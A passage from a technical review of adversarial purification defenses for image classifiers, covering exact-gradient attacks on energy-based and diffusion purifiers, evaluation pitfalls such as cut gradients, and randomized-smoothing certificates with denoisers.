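Because the attacker reuses the saved noise, the repeated step produces the same image as before. The method involves no approximation, so it returns the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation would with enough memory. Where both methods fitted in memory, Du, Hill and Cai found that the two gradients differed by only about $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$.

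GPU memory use stays constant regardless of run length, while the time roughly doubles. The saved images accumulate in the computer's main memory, but they are small. An image and its noise together contain 6,144 numbers, or about 25 kilobytes at standard precision, so a run of 1,500 steps needs about 37 megabytes.

Researchers had already used this kind of recomputation against diffusion purifiers, for example in *DiffAttack* (2023), *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) and *ADBM* (2024). Applying it to the Langevin defense mostly just takes longer, because the defense runs 1,500 steps where diffusion purifiers need dozens. With 100 attack steps and 20 sampling runs per step, each image took about 13 minutes, and the 510 images took four and a half days. At that speed, the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take three months.

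### Results on the smooth EBM

Du, Hill and Cai attacked an energy network they trained themselves, which they call the Smooth EBM. It has the same structure as the original but a different activation function, the nonlinear function applied after each layer. Purification still takes 1,500 Langevin steps. The classifier is an ordinarily trained network that labels 95.1% of the 510 images correctly without a purifier.

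The table shows accuracy in percent. The attacks used 100 steps and averaged gradients over 20 runs. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Attack | Budget | Natural, 50 runs | Robust, 1 run | Robust, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with the identity | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 84.5 | 44.1 | 49.8 |
| Exact gradients, PGD | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 84.5 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
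| Exact gradients, AutoPGD | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 85.7 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| BPDA with the identity | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 84.5 | 63.3 | 73.1 |
| Exact gradients, PGD | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 84.5 | 42.0 | 41.8 |

Under the exact $\ell_\infty$ attack, only 31 of the 510 images (6.1%) kept their correct label, fewer than random guessing among ten classes would give. The sampling uncertainty is about two points in either direction, which is negligible next to the 44-point gap. Standard adversarial training keeps 45.8% at the same budget, so this network loses the advantage over it that the BPDA test suggested. MEFA also lowered the accuracy of two diffusion purifiers, but only to between 35% and 43%.

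The defense did better under the $\ell_2$ attack, but that attack allows smaller perturbations. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with $\ell_2$ norm up to 1.74, about three and a half times the $\ell_2$ attack's limit of 0.5. Even under the $\ell_2$ attack, accuracy was 31 points lower with exact gradients than with BPDA.

Hill and colleagues had argued that no attacker could get informative gradients through chaotic sampling. The smooth network is a counterexample if its sampling is also chaotic, but the paper doesn't report a Lyapunov exponent for it. More generally, it is doubtful that a long run can erase everything useful to an attacker, because the purified image can be classified correctly only if the sampler preserves information about the class from the first step to the last. An attacker with accurate gradients can look for small changes to the input that alter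 this information.

### Whether the original defense was broken

MEFA broke a close variant of the original defense, with a smooth network in place of the original one. The paper's main text compares the new 6.1% with the 54.9% that Hill and colleagues reported for the original network, as if both figures described the same defense. An appendix explains why Du, Hill and Cai changed the network.

The original energy network uses the Leaky ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.05. This makes the energy piecewise linear, meaning it is linear within each of many small regions and changes slope only at their borders. Inside a region the second derivatives are zero, so the derivative of each Langevin step is exactly the identity matrix. The exact gradient through the original sampler is therefore the same as the BPDA gradient, and computing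 it with checkpointing gives no improvement.

The gradient is exact, but the attacker can't use it to learn what the sampler does. Suppose a single pixel has a V-shaped energy with its lowest point at 0.5, and two chains start 0.031 apart and receive the same noise. While both are on the same side of 0.5, the slope pushes them equally and the gap stays the same. When they are on opposite sides, the slopes push them together. Over 1,500 steps this usually closes most of the gap, so the sampler removes the perturbation much as it does in a smooth valley. Yet the derivative of every step is 1, as if the perturbation survived in full. Averaging over more runs doesn't help, because the derivative is 1 in every run. This is a case of shattered gradients, as with purifiers that round pixel values.

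The smooth version replaces the sharp bend with a rounded one:

$$\mathrm{SoftLeakyReLU}(x) = (1-a)\,x + a\sqrt{x^2+e^2} - a e, \qquad a = 0.49,\; e = 0.01$$

The smooth function's slope rises gradually from 0.02 to 1 as $x$ passes through zero, so its second derivatives are no longer zero and the exact gradient includes the curvature that BPDA leaves out. The paper also suggests that Leaky ReLU makes gradients vanish, because slopes of 0.05 across five layers multiply to about $3\times10^{-7}$. That can't explain the difference between the two networks, since the smooth function has an even lower slope for negative inputs.

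The two networks behave alike apart from their gradients. When Du, Hill and Cai ran BPDA with an adaptive step size on both, the original kept 53.5% accuracy and the smooth version 55.1%. Natural accuracy was 81.1% for the original and 84.5% for the smooth version. The original therefore probably has about as many adversarial examples as the smooth version, only harder to find, but nobody has demonstrated this.

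The original network could be tested in several ways. An attacker could craft images against the smooth network and submit them to the original, as Carlini and Wagner did with copies of MagNet's autoencoders. The attacker could also run the original sampler forwards and use the smooth activation function only to compute gradients, which is BPDA with a much better substitute than the identity. A third option is a gradient-free search such as SPSA. The paper reports none of these tests and leaves defenses with non-smooth activation functions to future work. It describes its own test as the first exact-gradient evaluation of the EBM defense. No earlier one has turned up, nor has any later reply or independent replication.

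### When an attack counts as a success

As Hill and colleagues had pointed out, a random purifier can cause a wrong label by chance, so an evaluator who stops an iterative attack at the first wrong label overstates the attack's success. Du, Hill and Cai plotted one example in which the first wrong label occurred by chance, when the loss was still much lower than the level it reached after about 20 steps.

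They therefore separate the attack from the test. The attack saves one perturbed image per input, the last one for PGD and a misclassified one with high loss for AutoPGD. The evaluator then purifies each saved image many times with new noise, averages the logits, and counts the attack as successful only if the averaged prediction is wrong. The test takes 27 seconds per image with the EBM, so an evaluator can try different numbers of purification runs without repeating the 13-minute attack.

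To choose that number, they purified each adversarial image in ten trials with 1, 20, 50 and 100 runs per trial, and tested whether the correct class's logit was clearly separated from the highest wrong-class logit. More runs gave a clear result for more images, and they chose 50 to balance clear results against computation. In a check on 60 images with a diffusion purifier, three validations with one run each gave robust accuracies from 48% to 58%, while three with 50 runs each gave 55% to 58%.

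Averaging over runs strengthens whichever label is already more common. An image classified correctly in 70% of single runs will usually be classified correctly by the average, while one classified correctly in only 30% will usually be misclassified. This is why going from one run to 50 raised the smooth EBM's natural accuracy from 75.9% to 84.5% but lowered its robust accuracy from 8.4% to 6.1%.

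The procedure can also show that an attack was weaker than its paper claimed. *DiffAttack* reported 46.9% robust accuracy for a diffusion purifier, but Du, Hill and Cai measured 61.6% when they reran the attack and validated its images with 50 runs. The two figures come from different samples of images, which may account for some of the difference.

The original evaluation by Hill and colleagues guarded against the crudest version of this error with a 150-run check. But they ran the check whenever a perturbation seemed to work, at any of 50 steps, so each image had several chances to produce a lucky result. MEFA allows only one saved image per input, so luck is unlikely to explain much of its 6.1%.

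*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues that randomness makes defenses harder to test and brings little verified robustness, and recommends that designers supply a deterministic version for evaluation. Averaging the prediction over 50 runs comes close to such a version. But if a service purifies each image only once and accepts repeated submissions, the attacker needs only one success. If an image gets the wrong label in 10% of runs, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one wrong label. For such a service, counting an attack as successful at the first misclassified run is a better measure.

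## Score and diffusion models as purifiers

The long-run Langevin sampler took 1,500 steps because it removed the perturbation gradually. Purifiers built from 2021 onwards need a hundred steps or fewer. They add a lot of noise at once to mask the perturbation, then remove the noise with a network trained on noisy images. The best-known of them, DiffPure, claimed 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% for standard adversarial training. Against attacks that use exact gradients, the same kind of defense keeps about 42%.

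### Learning the gradient of the log-density

A Langevin sampler has to differentiate the energy to find out which way to move, whereas a score network outputs the direction itself. The score is the gradient of the log-density of images that carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and it has a simple link to denoising known as Tweedie's formula:

$$s(y;\sigma) = \nabla_y \log p_\sigma(y), \qquad \mathbb{E}[X \mid Y = y] = y + \sigma^2\, s(y;\sigma)$$

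Here $y$ is the noisy image and the expectation is the best guess at the clean one. If a noisy pixel has the value 0.70, the noise level is 0.1 and the score at that pixel is −10, the best guess is 0.70 − 0.1² × 10 = 0.60. A network that has learned to remove noise has therefore also learned the score. Training does not need the Langevin chains that made EBMs slow to train. The attacker also benefits, because differentiating one purification step takes only first derivatives of a score network, while an EBM step takes second derivatives.

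Yoon, Hwang and Lee apply this in *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021). Their purifier adds noise, then moves the image along the score for ten steps. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues object in *PurSAMERE* (2026) that this procedure only looks for a point where the score is zero. Such a point can be a saddle of the density instead of a peak, or a false zero caused by the network's inaccuracy. The evaluation was the larger problem, since Croce and colleagues retested the purifier and found half the reported robust accuracy.

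### Partway forward and back

A diffusion model chains many such denoising steps. Its forward process repeatedly scales down an image's pixel values slightly and adds a little noise, until only noise is left. The reverse process starts from noise and uses the learned network to undo these steps. Some versions, such as DDPM, use a fixed set of discrete steps, while others treat time as continuous and describe the process with a stochastic differential equation (SDE).

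DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), runs the forward process only partway, to a time $t^*$, and then reverses it:

1. Add noise in one go, $x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows.
2. Solve the reverse SDE from $t^*$ back to 0, which uses the score at every step and adds fresh noise along the way.
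3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

The reverse equation is

$$dx = \big[\mu(x,t) - \sigma(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\big]\,dt + \sigma(t)\,d\bar w$$

where $\mu$ is the drift of the forward process, $\sigma(t)$ is the strength of its noise and $d\bar w$ is the random part.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images converge as more noise is added to both. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the theorem does not guarantee that the denoised image belongs to the same class as the original. With enough noise, the reverse process will return a good image of a different class.

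### How much noise to add

A one-pixel example shows the trade-off between removing an attack and keeping the input in its original class. Suppose clean values cluster around 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each cluster. The purifier adds noise, decides which cluster is nearer, and applies Tweedie's formula for that cluster. The table shows how much of a small attack remains and how often a value that started at 1 ends up in the wrong cluster.

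| Noise level | Share of the perturbation left | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | almost never |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 16% |

In this toy example, some noise levels remove the perturbation and still preserve the class, because the classes lie 20 standard deviations apart. Real classes are closer together, and real perturbations are harder to remove with noise than they look. Noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the pixel range, about eight times the usual budget of 8/255, is enough to keep any single pixel from revealing the attack. But the whole perturbation has a length of up to 1.74, or seven standard deviations of the noise, and a test given both candidate images would confuse them only about once in 4,000 tries. To make that test fail three times in ten, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.74 times the full pixel range,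 which would destroy the image. At any usable noise level, the perturbation is hidden but not destroyed, and an attacker can look for one that the denoiser will treat as part of the image.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to improve the trade-off itself. Their purifier adds much more noise than DiffPure in both the forward and reverse processes, and it corrects the image during denoising so that it ends in a ring around the input. The outer edge keeps the image close enough to the input to preserve its class. The inner edge keeps it out of the input's immediate neighborhood, where many images are also misclassified if the input is adversarial.

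### Robust accuracy as the gradients improved

Nie and colleagues reported 89.0% natural and 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a WideResNet-28-10 classifier at 8/255. They computed the attack gradient with the adjoint method, which solves another SDE backwards in time to carry the gradient from the output to the input. This method keeps memory use constant regardless of the number of purification steps, but the gradient is approximate.

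In 2023, Lee and Kim proposed an attack that replaces the defender's long reverse process with one that has far fewer steps. The attacker computes exact gradients through this surrogate, then tests the resulting image on the full purifier. The surrogate changes images in nearly the same way as the full purifier, so its gradient guides the attack much better than one computed without the purifier.

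*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* compares these methods under attacks that use exact gradients, which gradient checkpointing makes feasible. The figures below are for WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, with predictions averaged over 50 purification runs. Both purifiers take 100 denoising steps and keep about 93% natural accuracy at best.

| Gradient through the purifier | Images | Score SDE purifier | DDPM purifier |
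|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (BPDA) | 510 | 86.1% | 76.5% |
| Adjoint method | 60 | 91.7% | not tested |
| DiffAttack | 510 | 61.6% | 67.7% |
| Surrogate with fewer steps | 510 | 50.6% | not tested |
| Exact | 510 | 42.8% | 35.3% |

The percentages in the adjoint row are possible with 60 images but not with the 100 that Du, Hill and Cai say they used. Either way, the adjoint attack hardly worked, and it left far more accuracy than the 70.6% that Nie and colleagues had measured with it. Part of the difference may come from chance errors counted as successful attacks. The adjoint method was also the slowest, at 23 minutes per image, compared with 18 for exact gradients and 4 for the surrogate.

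Unlike the original EBM, diffusion networks already use a smooth activation function, so the exact attack applies to the pretrained models as they are.

The remaining 42.8% is below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017, and well below the results of later adversarial training. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists three adversarially trained networks of the same architecture with robust accuracies of 65% to 66%. The purifiers do better against $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 0.5, where attacks using exact gradients left the score SDE with 77.7% accuracy and the DDPM purifier with 68.2%.

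Many of the images that survive a normal attack seem to do so because the attacker doesn't know which random numbers the purifier will draw. Hoang and colleagues quote results from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* for an attacker who does know them. At 8/255, a DDPM purifier kept 16.8% robust accuracy, and a version that adds no fresh noise while denoising kept 5.0%. This attacker is stronger than the usual white-box one and may be unrealistic.

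The diffusion model's training data also affect robustness. Du, Hill and Cai put a DDPM purifier trained on photographs of food in front of the CIFAR-10 classifier. Natural accuracy was surprisingly high at 82.8%, but robust accuracy under the exact attack was only 7.7%. With a model trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, robust accuracy was 37.9%, about the same as with the model trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

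### Why the identity is a poor substitute here

BPDA with the identity function broke PixelDefend, but it left the score SDE purifier with 86.1% accuracy, more than 40 points higher than under the exact attack. The attacker assumes that the purifier returns roughly what it receives, and that a small change in the input produces the same change in the output. The second assumption fails in the toy example with noise of 0.5. Inside a cluster, the output changes only about 1/26 as much as the input. Near the midpoint between the clusters, the output changes more than the input, because a tiny change there can decide which cluster the value joins.

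*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that real diffusion purifiers fail the first assumption even on unmodified images. Mean filtering, Gaussian smoothing and JPEG compression largely preserved the structure of a clean image, whereas diffusion purifiers made stronger, structured changes to it. When random noise of ±16/255 was repeatedly added to each pixel, the purified output at many pixels shifted in the same direction whether the noise had raised or lowered the input. The purifiers seldom restored the original value and mostly moved the image elsewhere, which helps suppress noise but severely weakens attacks that assume a derivative of 1.

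In the study's transfer attack, the attacker crafted images against a three-step diffusion purifier and then tested them on other purifiers. The test used 500 ImageNet-type images, a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255. When the attacker treated the three-step purifier's gradient as the identity and averaged over the randomness, the images fooled the classifier 77.6% of the time behind a mean filter and 54.2% behind JPEG compression, but only 15.8% behind DiffPure. Differentiating through the three-step purifier instead raised the DiffPure figure to 63.6%, without using DiffPure's own gradients.

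### Perturbations that look like image content

DiffBreak (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) takes a different approach to attacking diffusion purifiers. It builds low-frequency perturbations, which vary slowly across the image like shading or a color cast, and limits their perceptual distance from the original image rather than the change to each pixel. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, while photographs have most of their contrast in the low ones, so the noise drowns out fine detail first and broad shading last. A denoiser is therefore likely to treat a slow change in shading as part of the picture and keep it.

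Wesego and Rooshenas ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, using 64 images in each of three trials and 20 purification runs per attack step. Robust accuracy was 0.0% for both a DiffPure-style purifier and a purifier that denoises in one step. These results are not comparable with those in the table above because the perceptual limit allows pixel changes larger than 8/255.

It's less clear that low frequencies are the deciding factor. In the transfer test on ImageNet-type images, *Shared Vulnerabilities* allowed DiffBreak the same perceptual distance that ordinary PGD through the surrogate had used. DiffBreak fooled the classifier behind DiffPure 53.0% of the time, compared with 63.6% for PGD. Good gradients may matter more than the shape of the perturbation, at least when the attacker uses a surrogate.

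### Larger images

On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues reported 40.9% robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 classifier and 44.4% for a WideResNet-50-2 at 4/255. Du, Hill and Cai attacked both with exact gradients on 100 images and found 22% and 34%, respectively. The small sample makes each of their figures uncertain by four or five points, so the comparison between the classifiers is unclear, and the drop for the WideResNet-50-2 is less certain than the drop for the ResNet-50.

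Nguyen and colleagues claim 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, for their noisier purifier, about two points above the best earlier result they cite. Their purifier takes 29 steps and about 1.1 seconds per image on an H100 graphics card, compared with 4.1 seconds for DiffPure and 47 for a purifier by Lee and Kim that repeats the process eight times. With so few steps, evaluators can also use ordinary backpropagation through the whole chain. The designers deliberately gave up the obscurity of a long chain, which had never offered much protection.

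### TARO: searching with several noise levels at once

Some recent purifiers have gone back to explicit search, the method of PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, but with a diffusion model to judge the candidates. They start from the input and take gradient steps on an objective. TARO (temporal adversarial rectification optimization) looks for an image that is probable at several noise levels together. With $p_t$ for the density of images blurred by noise level $t$, its objective is to maximize

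$$\int w(t)\,\log p_t(x)\,dt$$

where $w(t)$ weights the levels. Low noise levels preserve detail but may preserve the attack too. High levels remove the attack but also smooth away what distinguishes one class from another. This is DiffPure's trade-off again, and TARO tries to use both ends of it.

In practice each step uses two or three levels. With two, the purifier adds light noise to a copy of the current image and denoises it, giving $u_f$, then does the same with heavier noise, giving $u_c$. It combines the results into a target and moves the image towards it:

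$$u_\gamma = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c), \qquad \ell = \|\mathrm{sg}(u_\gamma) - x\|_2^2$$

The symbol sg means that the purifier treats the target as a constant when it computes its step. If a pixel is 0.40 in the heavy-noise version and 0.50 in the light-noise version, then $\gamma = 1.4$ produces a target of 0.54, higher than both. Wesego and Rooshenas used this value with 20 steps in their main tests. A setting above 1 favors images that are more probable under light blurring than under heavy blurring, instead of maximizing the weighted sum with positive weights. This brings back class detail but can exaggerate differences between the two versions.

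Their ablation shows that the defense is sensitive to that choice. At $\gamma = 0.5$, natural accuracy was 82.3% and robust accuracy was 73.6%. At $\gamma = 1.5$, they rose to 93.1% and 87.0%. At $\gamma = 3.0$, robust accuracy dropped to 55.8%, while natural accuracy stayed above 91%.

On CIFAR-10, TARO reached 88.3% robust accuracy with two noise levels and 88.6% with three, for WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, on 512 images per trial. Natural accuracy was about 93%. No adversarially trained network comes close to losing only five points under attack, but this test used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the 20-step loop. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack on 128 images and differentiated through the whole loop, the two-level version fell to 71.1%. Score-Opt, an earlier search method that uses one noise level at a time, kept 74.2% in the same test. The difference is within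 sampling error, so TARO's large advantage over Score-Opt under the approximate attack disappeared.

TARO kept only 69.2% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 0.5, about 19 points less than under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. In contrast, the purifiers that Du, Hill and Cai attacked with exact gradients were all much more accurate under $\ell_2$ attacks than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Wesego and Rooshenas explain that $\ell_2$ perturbations are smoother and more spread out, so the heavy-noise version corrects them less well. It's also possible that the $\ell_\infty$ attack was too weak, which the full-loop result supports. A penalty on disagreement between the noise levels raised TARO's $\ell_2$ accuracy to 89.0%, again under the one-step gradient.

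A hybrid version did much better in the full-loop test, with 87.5%, and kept 90.1% under the low-frequency attack that reduced DiffPure to zero. It adds a second model that has learned what adversarial perturbations look like and scores the difference between the input and the current image. This model is trained on generated attacks, so the hybrid loses the advantage of needing no knowledge of the attacker. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the plain two-level version was stronger, with 72.3% at 8/255 against 67.3% for the hybrid. The defense's designers ran all of these tests, and the most important one used only 128 images.

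### A gradient cut inside the purifier's loop

Wesego and Rooshenas also describe an error that can make any search-based purifier look robust. Such a purifier takes gradient steps on some guidance loss $L$, starting from the input $z_0$:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\,\nabla L(z_k), \qquad \frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2 L(z_k)$$

The attacker needs the derivative on the right, which includes the second derivatives of $L$. In PyTorch, the library most researchers use, the gradient function by default returns a plain array with no record of how the gradient depends on its input. The purifier still works because it only needs the gradient's values. An attacker who backpropagates through the loop, however, gets no second derivatives and no error message. Every factor becomes the identity matrix, so the attack is BPDA with the identity, even though it appears to be a full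 white-box attack.

The two-pixel example from MagNet shows the consequences. The classifier computes $4u_1 - 3u_2$ and labels the image A if the result is above 0.5. This time the purifier takes ten gradient steps of size 0.1 on the loss $(z_1 - z_2)^2$. Each step reduces the difference between the pixels to 60% of its previous value, so 0.6% remains after ten steps. For the image (0.55, 0.55), the cut gradient is the classifier's own, (4, −3). An attacker following it with a budget of 0.06 reaches (0.49, 0.61), which the purifier turns back into almost exactly (0.55, 0.55), so the label is still A. The true gradient is about (0.52, 0.48). Following it leads to (0.49, 0.49), which the purifier leaves unchanged, and the label becomes B.

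The remedy is a single option (create_graph=True) that tells PyTorch to keep the record, at a considerable cost in memory.

Wesego and Rooshenas demonstrated the error on CLIPure, a 2025 defense that searches in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions were 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With the record restored, AutoAttack reduced both to 0.0%.

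An attack on TARO can make the same mistake, because TARO's objective holds its target constant within each step. If the attacker's gradient also treats the target as a constant, then for plain gradient descent each factor in the gradient is a fixed multiple of the identity, and the denoiser drops out of the attack. To check for this, Wesego and Rooshenas stopped treating the target as a constant and attacked again. Accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 86.5%. This is reassuring about the constant, but the check used the standard 20-step PGD test, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the loop, which the 71.1% result measures directly.

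### PurSAMERE: a search for stable reconstructions

PurSAMERE also searches, but for an image that changes little when noise is added and then removed. Hoang and colleagues measure this by the expected reconstruction error:

$$R(x;\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\Xi}\Big[\big\|x - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Y_\sigma = x+\sigma\Xi]\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $\Xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and the inner expectation is the denoiser's best guess. For small noise and an image with $d$ values, they show that

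$$R(x;\sigma) \approx d + \sigma^2\|s(x)\|_2^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla s(x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every image. The squared score is smallest where the density is flat, and the last term is lowest where the log-density curves downwards. Together, these two terms favor peaks over saddle points, which answers the objection to Yoon's method. Much like PixelDefend, the method aims for a nearby image where the density is locally highest, so it is open to the same doubt about whether such an image always keeps the right class.

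The search minimizes the worst value of $R$ within an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.5, to avoid narrow dips that exist only because the score network is inaccurate. It stays within a set radius of the input. It takes 232 steps at decreasing noise levels and estimates $R$ at each step from four noise samples. The seeds are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. Hoang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the attacker can know everything and an evaluator doesn't have to average over runs.

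They tested the defense on the full CIFAR-10 test set, using a WideResNet-28-10 that had also been trained on purified images. The attack was 20 steps of BPDA, which treated the purifier as the identity in the backward pass, with known random seeds and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Search radius | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 91.2% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 63.4% |
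| 3.0 | 85.7% | 69.1% |

Running the attack for 200 smaller steps on 1,000 images lowered the last figure only to 67.9%. But a wider radius lets the purifier change the image more, which makes the identity a less accurate approximation of the purifier. Some of the 21-point gain down the table may therefore come from a weaker attack rather than real robustness, and these data can't distinguish the two.

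Hoang and colleagues used the identity in place of the purifier's derivative because clipping and iterative optimization make the purifier hard to differentiate. But clipping has a usable derivative almost everywhere, and Du, Hill and Cai computed exact gradients through a loop more than six times as long, with a gradient computation at every step. An attack on PurSAMERE with exact gradients, using a record of the operations inside the loop, looks feasible. The PurSAMERE paper includes neither this attack nor a gradient-free search.

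The comparison with other purifiers is probably unfair for the same reason. PurSAMERE's results appear beside a robust accuracy of 42.2% for DiffPure, taken from *ADBM* and labeled as BPDA with 20 random runs. But Du, Hill and Cai found that DiffPure's type of purifier has a robust accuracy of 86.1% under identity BPDA and 42% to 43% under attacks with exact gradients, so the 42.2% almost certainly comes from an attack that differentiates through the purifier. On the available evidence, PurSAMERE's 69.1% is its robust accuracy under the weaker kind of attack, which made DiffPure look twice as robust as it was.

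## Denoisers with a robustness certificate

Every robust accuracy in the previous sections is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority label. A theorem gives a distance, the certified radius, within which no attack can change that label. The theorem still applies if the defender denoises each copy before classifying it, which makes the method a purifier.

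### The majority vote and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often under noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\delta)=c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ gives the top label with probability at least $\underline{p}$, and $\underline{p}$ is above one half. Then $g$ gives the same label to every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

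$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a probability of 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives a radius of 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits the defender's measurement, which is that $f$ answers A on at least 90% of the noisy copies of $x$. An attacker's perturbation only shifts this cloud of copies. Of all classifiers that answer A on 90% of the original cloud, the one that answers A least often on the shifted cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, with all its wrong answers on the side the attacker moves towards. That boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from $x$, or 0.64 for a standard deviation of 0.5. After a shift of 0.3, at least 75% of the copies still get the label A. After a shift of 0.64, the center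 of the cloud reaches the boundary and this classifier's vote is tied.

Any real network does at least as well as this worst case. The 90% figure alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for every longer shift, some classifier with the same 90% changes its majority label.

The argument doesn't use the gradients or architecture of $f$, and $f$ may even be random, so obfuscated gradients can't produce a false certificate. It does require that changing the input shifts the noisy input's distribution by the same amount and leaves its shape unchanged. The Langevin defense of Hill and colleagues also averages predictions over many random runs, but no such simple rule describes how the sampler's output changes with the input.

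### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then 100,000 new copies to count how often that label occurs. From the count they compute a lower bound on the label's probability, and this bound is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label A, the bound is 0.900. If the bound is one half or less, the method abstains.

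The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, or 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$. With 100 copies that all agree, the radius for the same σ is only 0.75.

The theorem guarantees that the label stays constant, but the label may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, the share of test images that the method labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.

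### A radius of 0.64 and a budget of 8/255

The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74, so a certified $\ell_2$ radius of 0.64 does not cover it. The largest $\ell_\infty$ budget that fits inside that radius is $0.64/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.9/255. To cover 8/255 at the same noise level, the classifier would have to give the same label to about 99.975% of the noisy copies.

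ImageNet images usually have 224 × 224 pixels with three color channels, or 150,528 values, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 6.1. Certifying that radius with noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 1$ would take about 12 billion noisy copies of the image, all of which the classifier would have to give the same label. The usual radius for ImageNet results, 0.5, covers an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only a third of 1/255.

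Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears. For example, averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. $\sigma$ could therefore grow with image width, as the $\ell_2$ length of a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget does, but researchers test the same three noise levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) on both datasets. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise, and several negative results about smoothing.

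### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

Smoothing works with any classifier, but an ordinary one gives poor certificates because it has never seen images this noisy. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier alone and put a denoising network $D$ in front of it:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big[f(D(x+\delta))=c\big]$$

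MagNet relied on its denoising autoencoders to remove the attacker's changes, whereas the denoiser in denoised smoothing only has to remove noise that the defender has added.

The theorem treats the denoiser and the classifier together as $f$, so the guarantee holds for any denoiser. A poor denoiser makes the vote less decisive, which leads to smaller radii and more abstentions. A denoiser that turned every input into the same image would give the largest possible radius on every CIFAR-10 image, but accuracy would be only 10%.

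Salman and colleagues tried two objectives for training the denoiser. One minimizes the squared difference between the denoised and original images. The other, the stability objective, trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same label it gives the original. The stability objective gave higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. A defender without access to the classifier's internals can train the denoiser using similar classifiers instead.

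On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.5, a pretrained ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% without a denoiser. A denoiser trained on the classifier itself raised this to 33%, and one trained on substitute classifiers raised it to 31%. Salman and colleagues also put denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, whose models they could only query.

### Diffusion models as one-step denoisers

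Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a pretrained diffusion model, which handles all levels. Diffusion models expect an image scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ with noise of variance $1-\alpha$, so the defender chooses the step at which

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

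and multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha}$. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single call.

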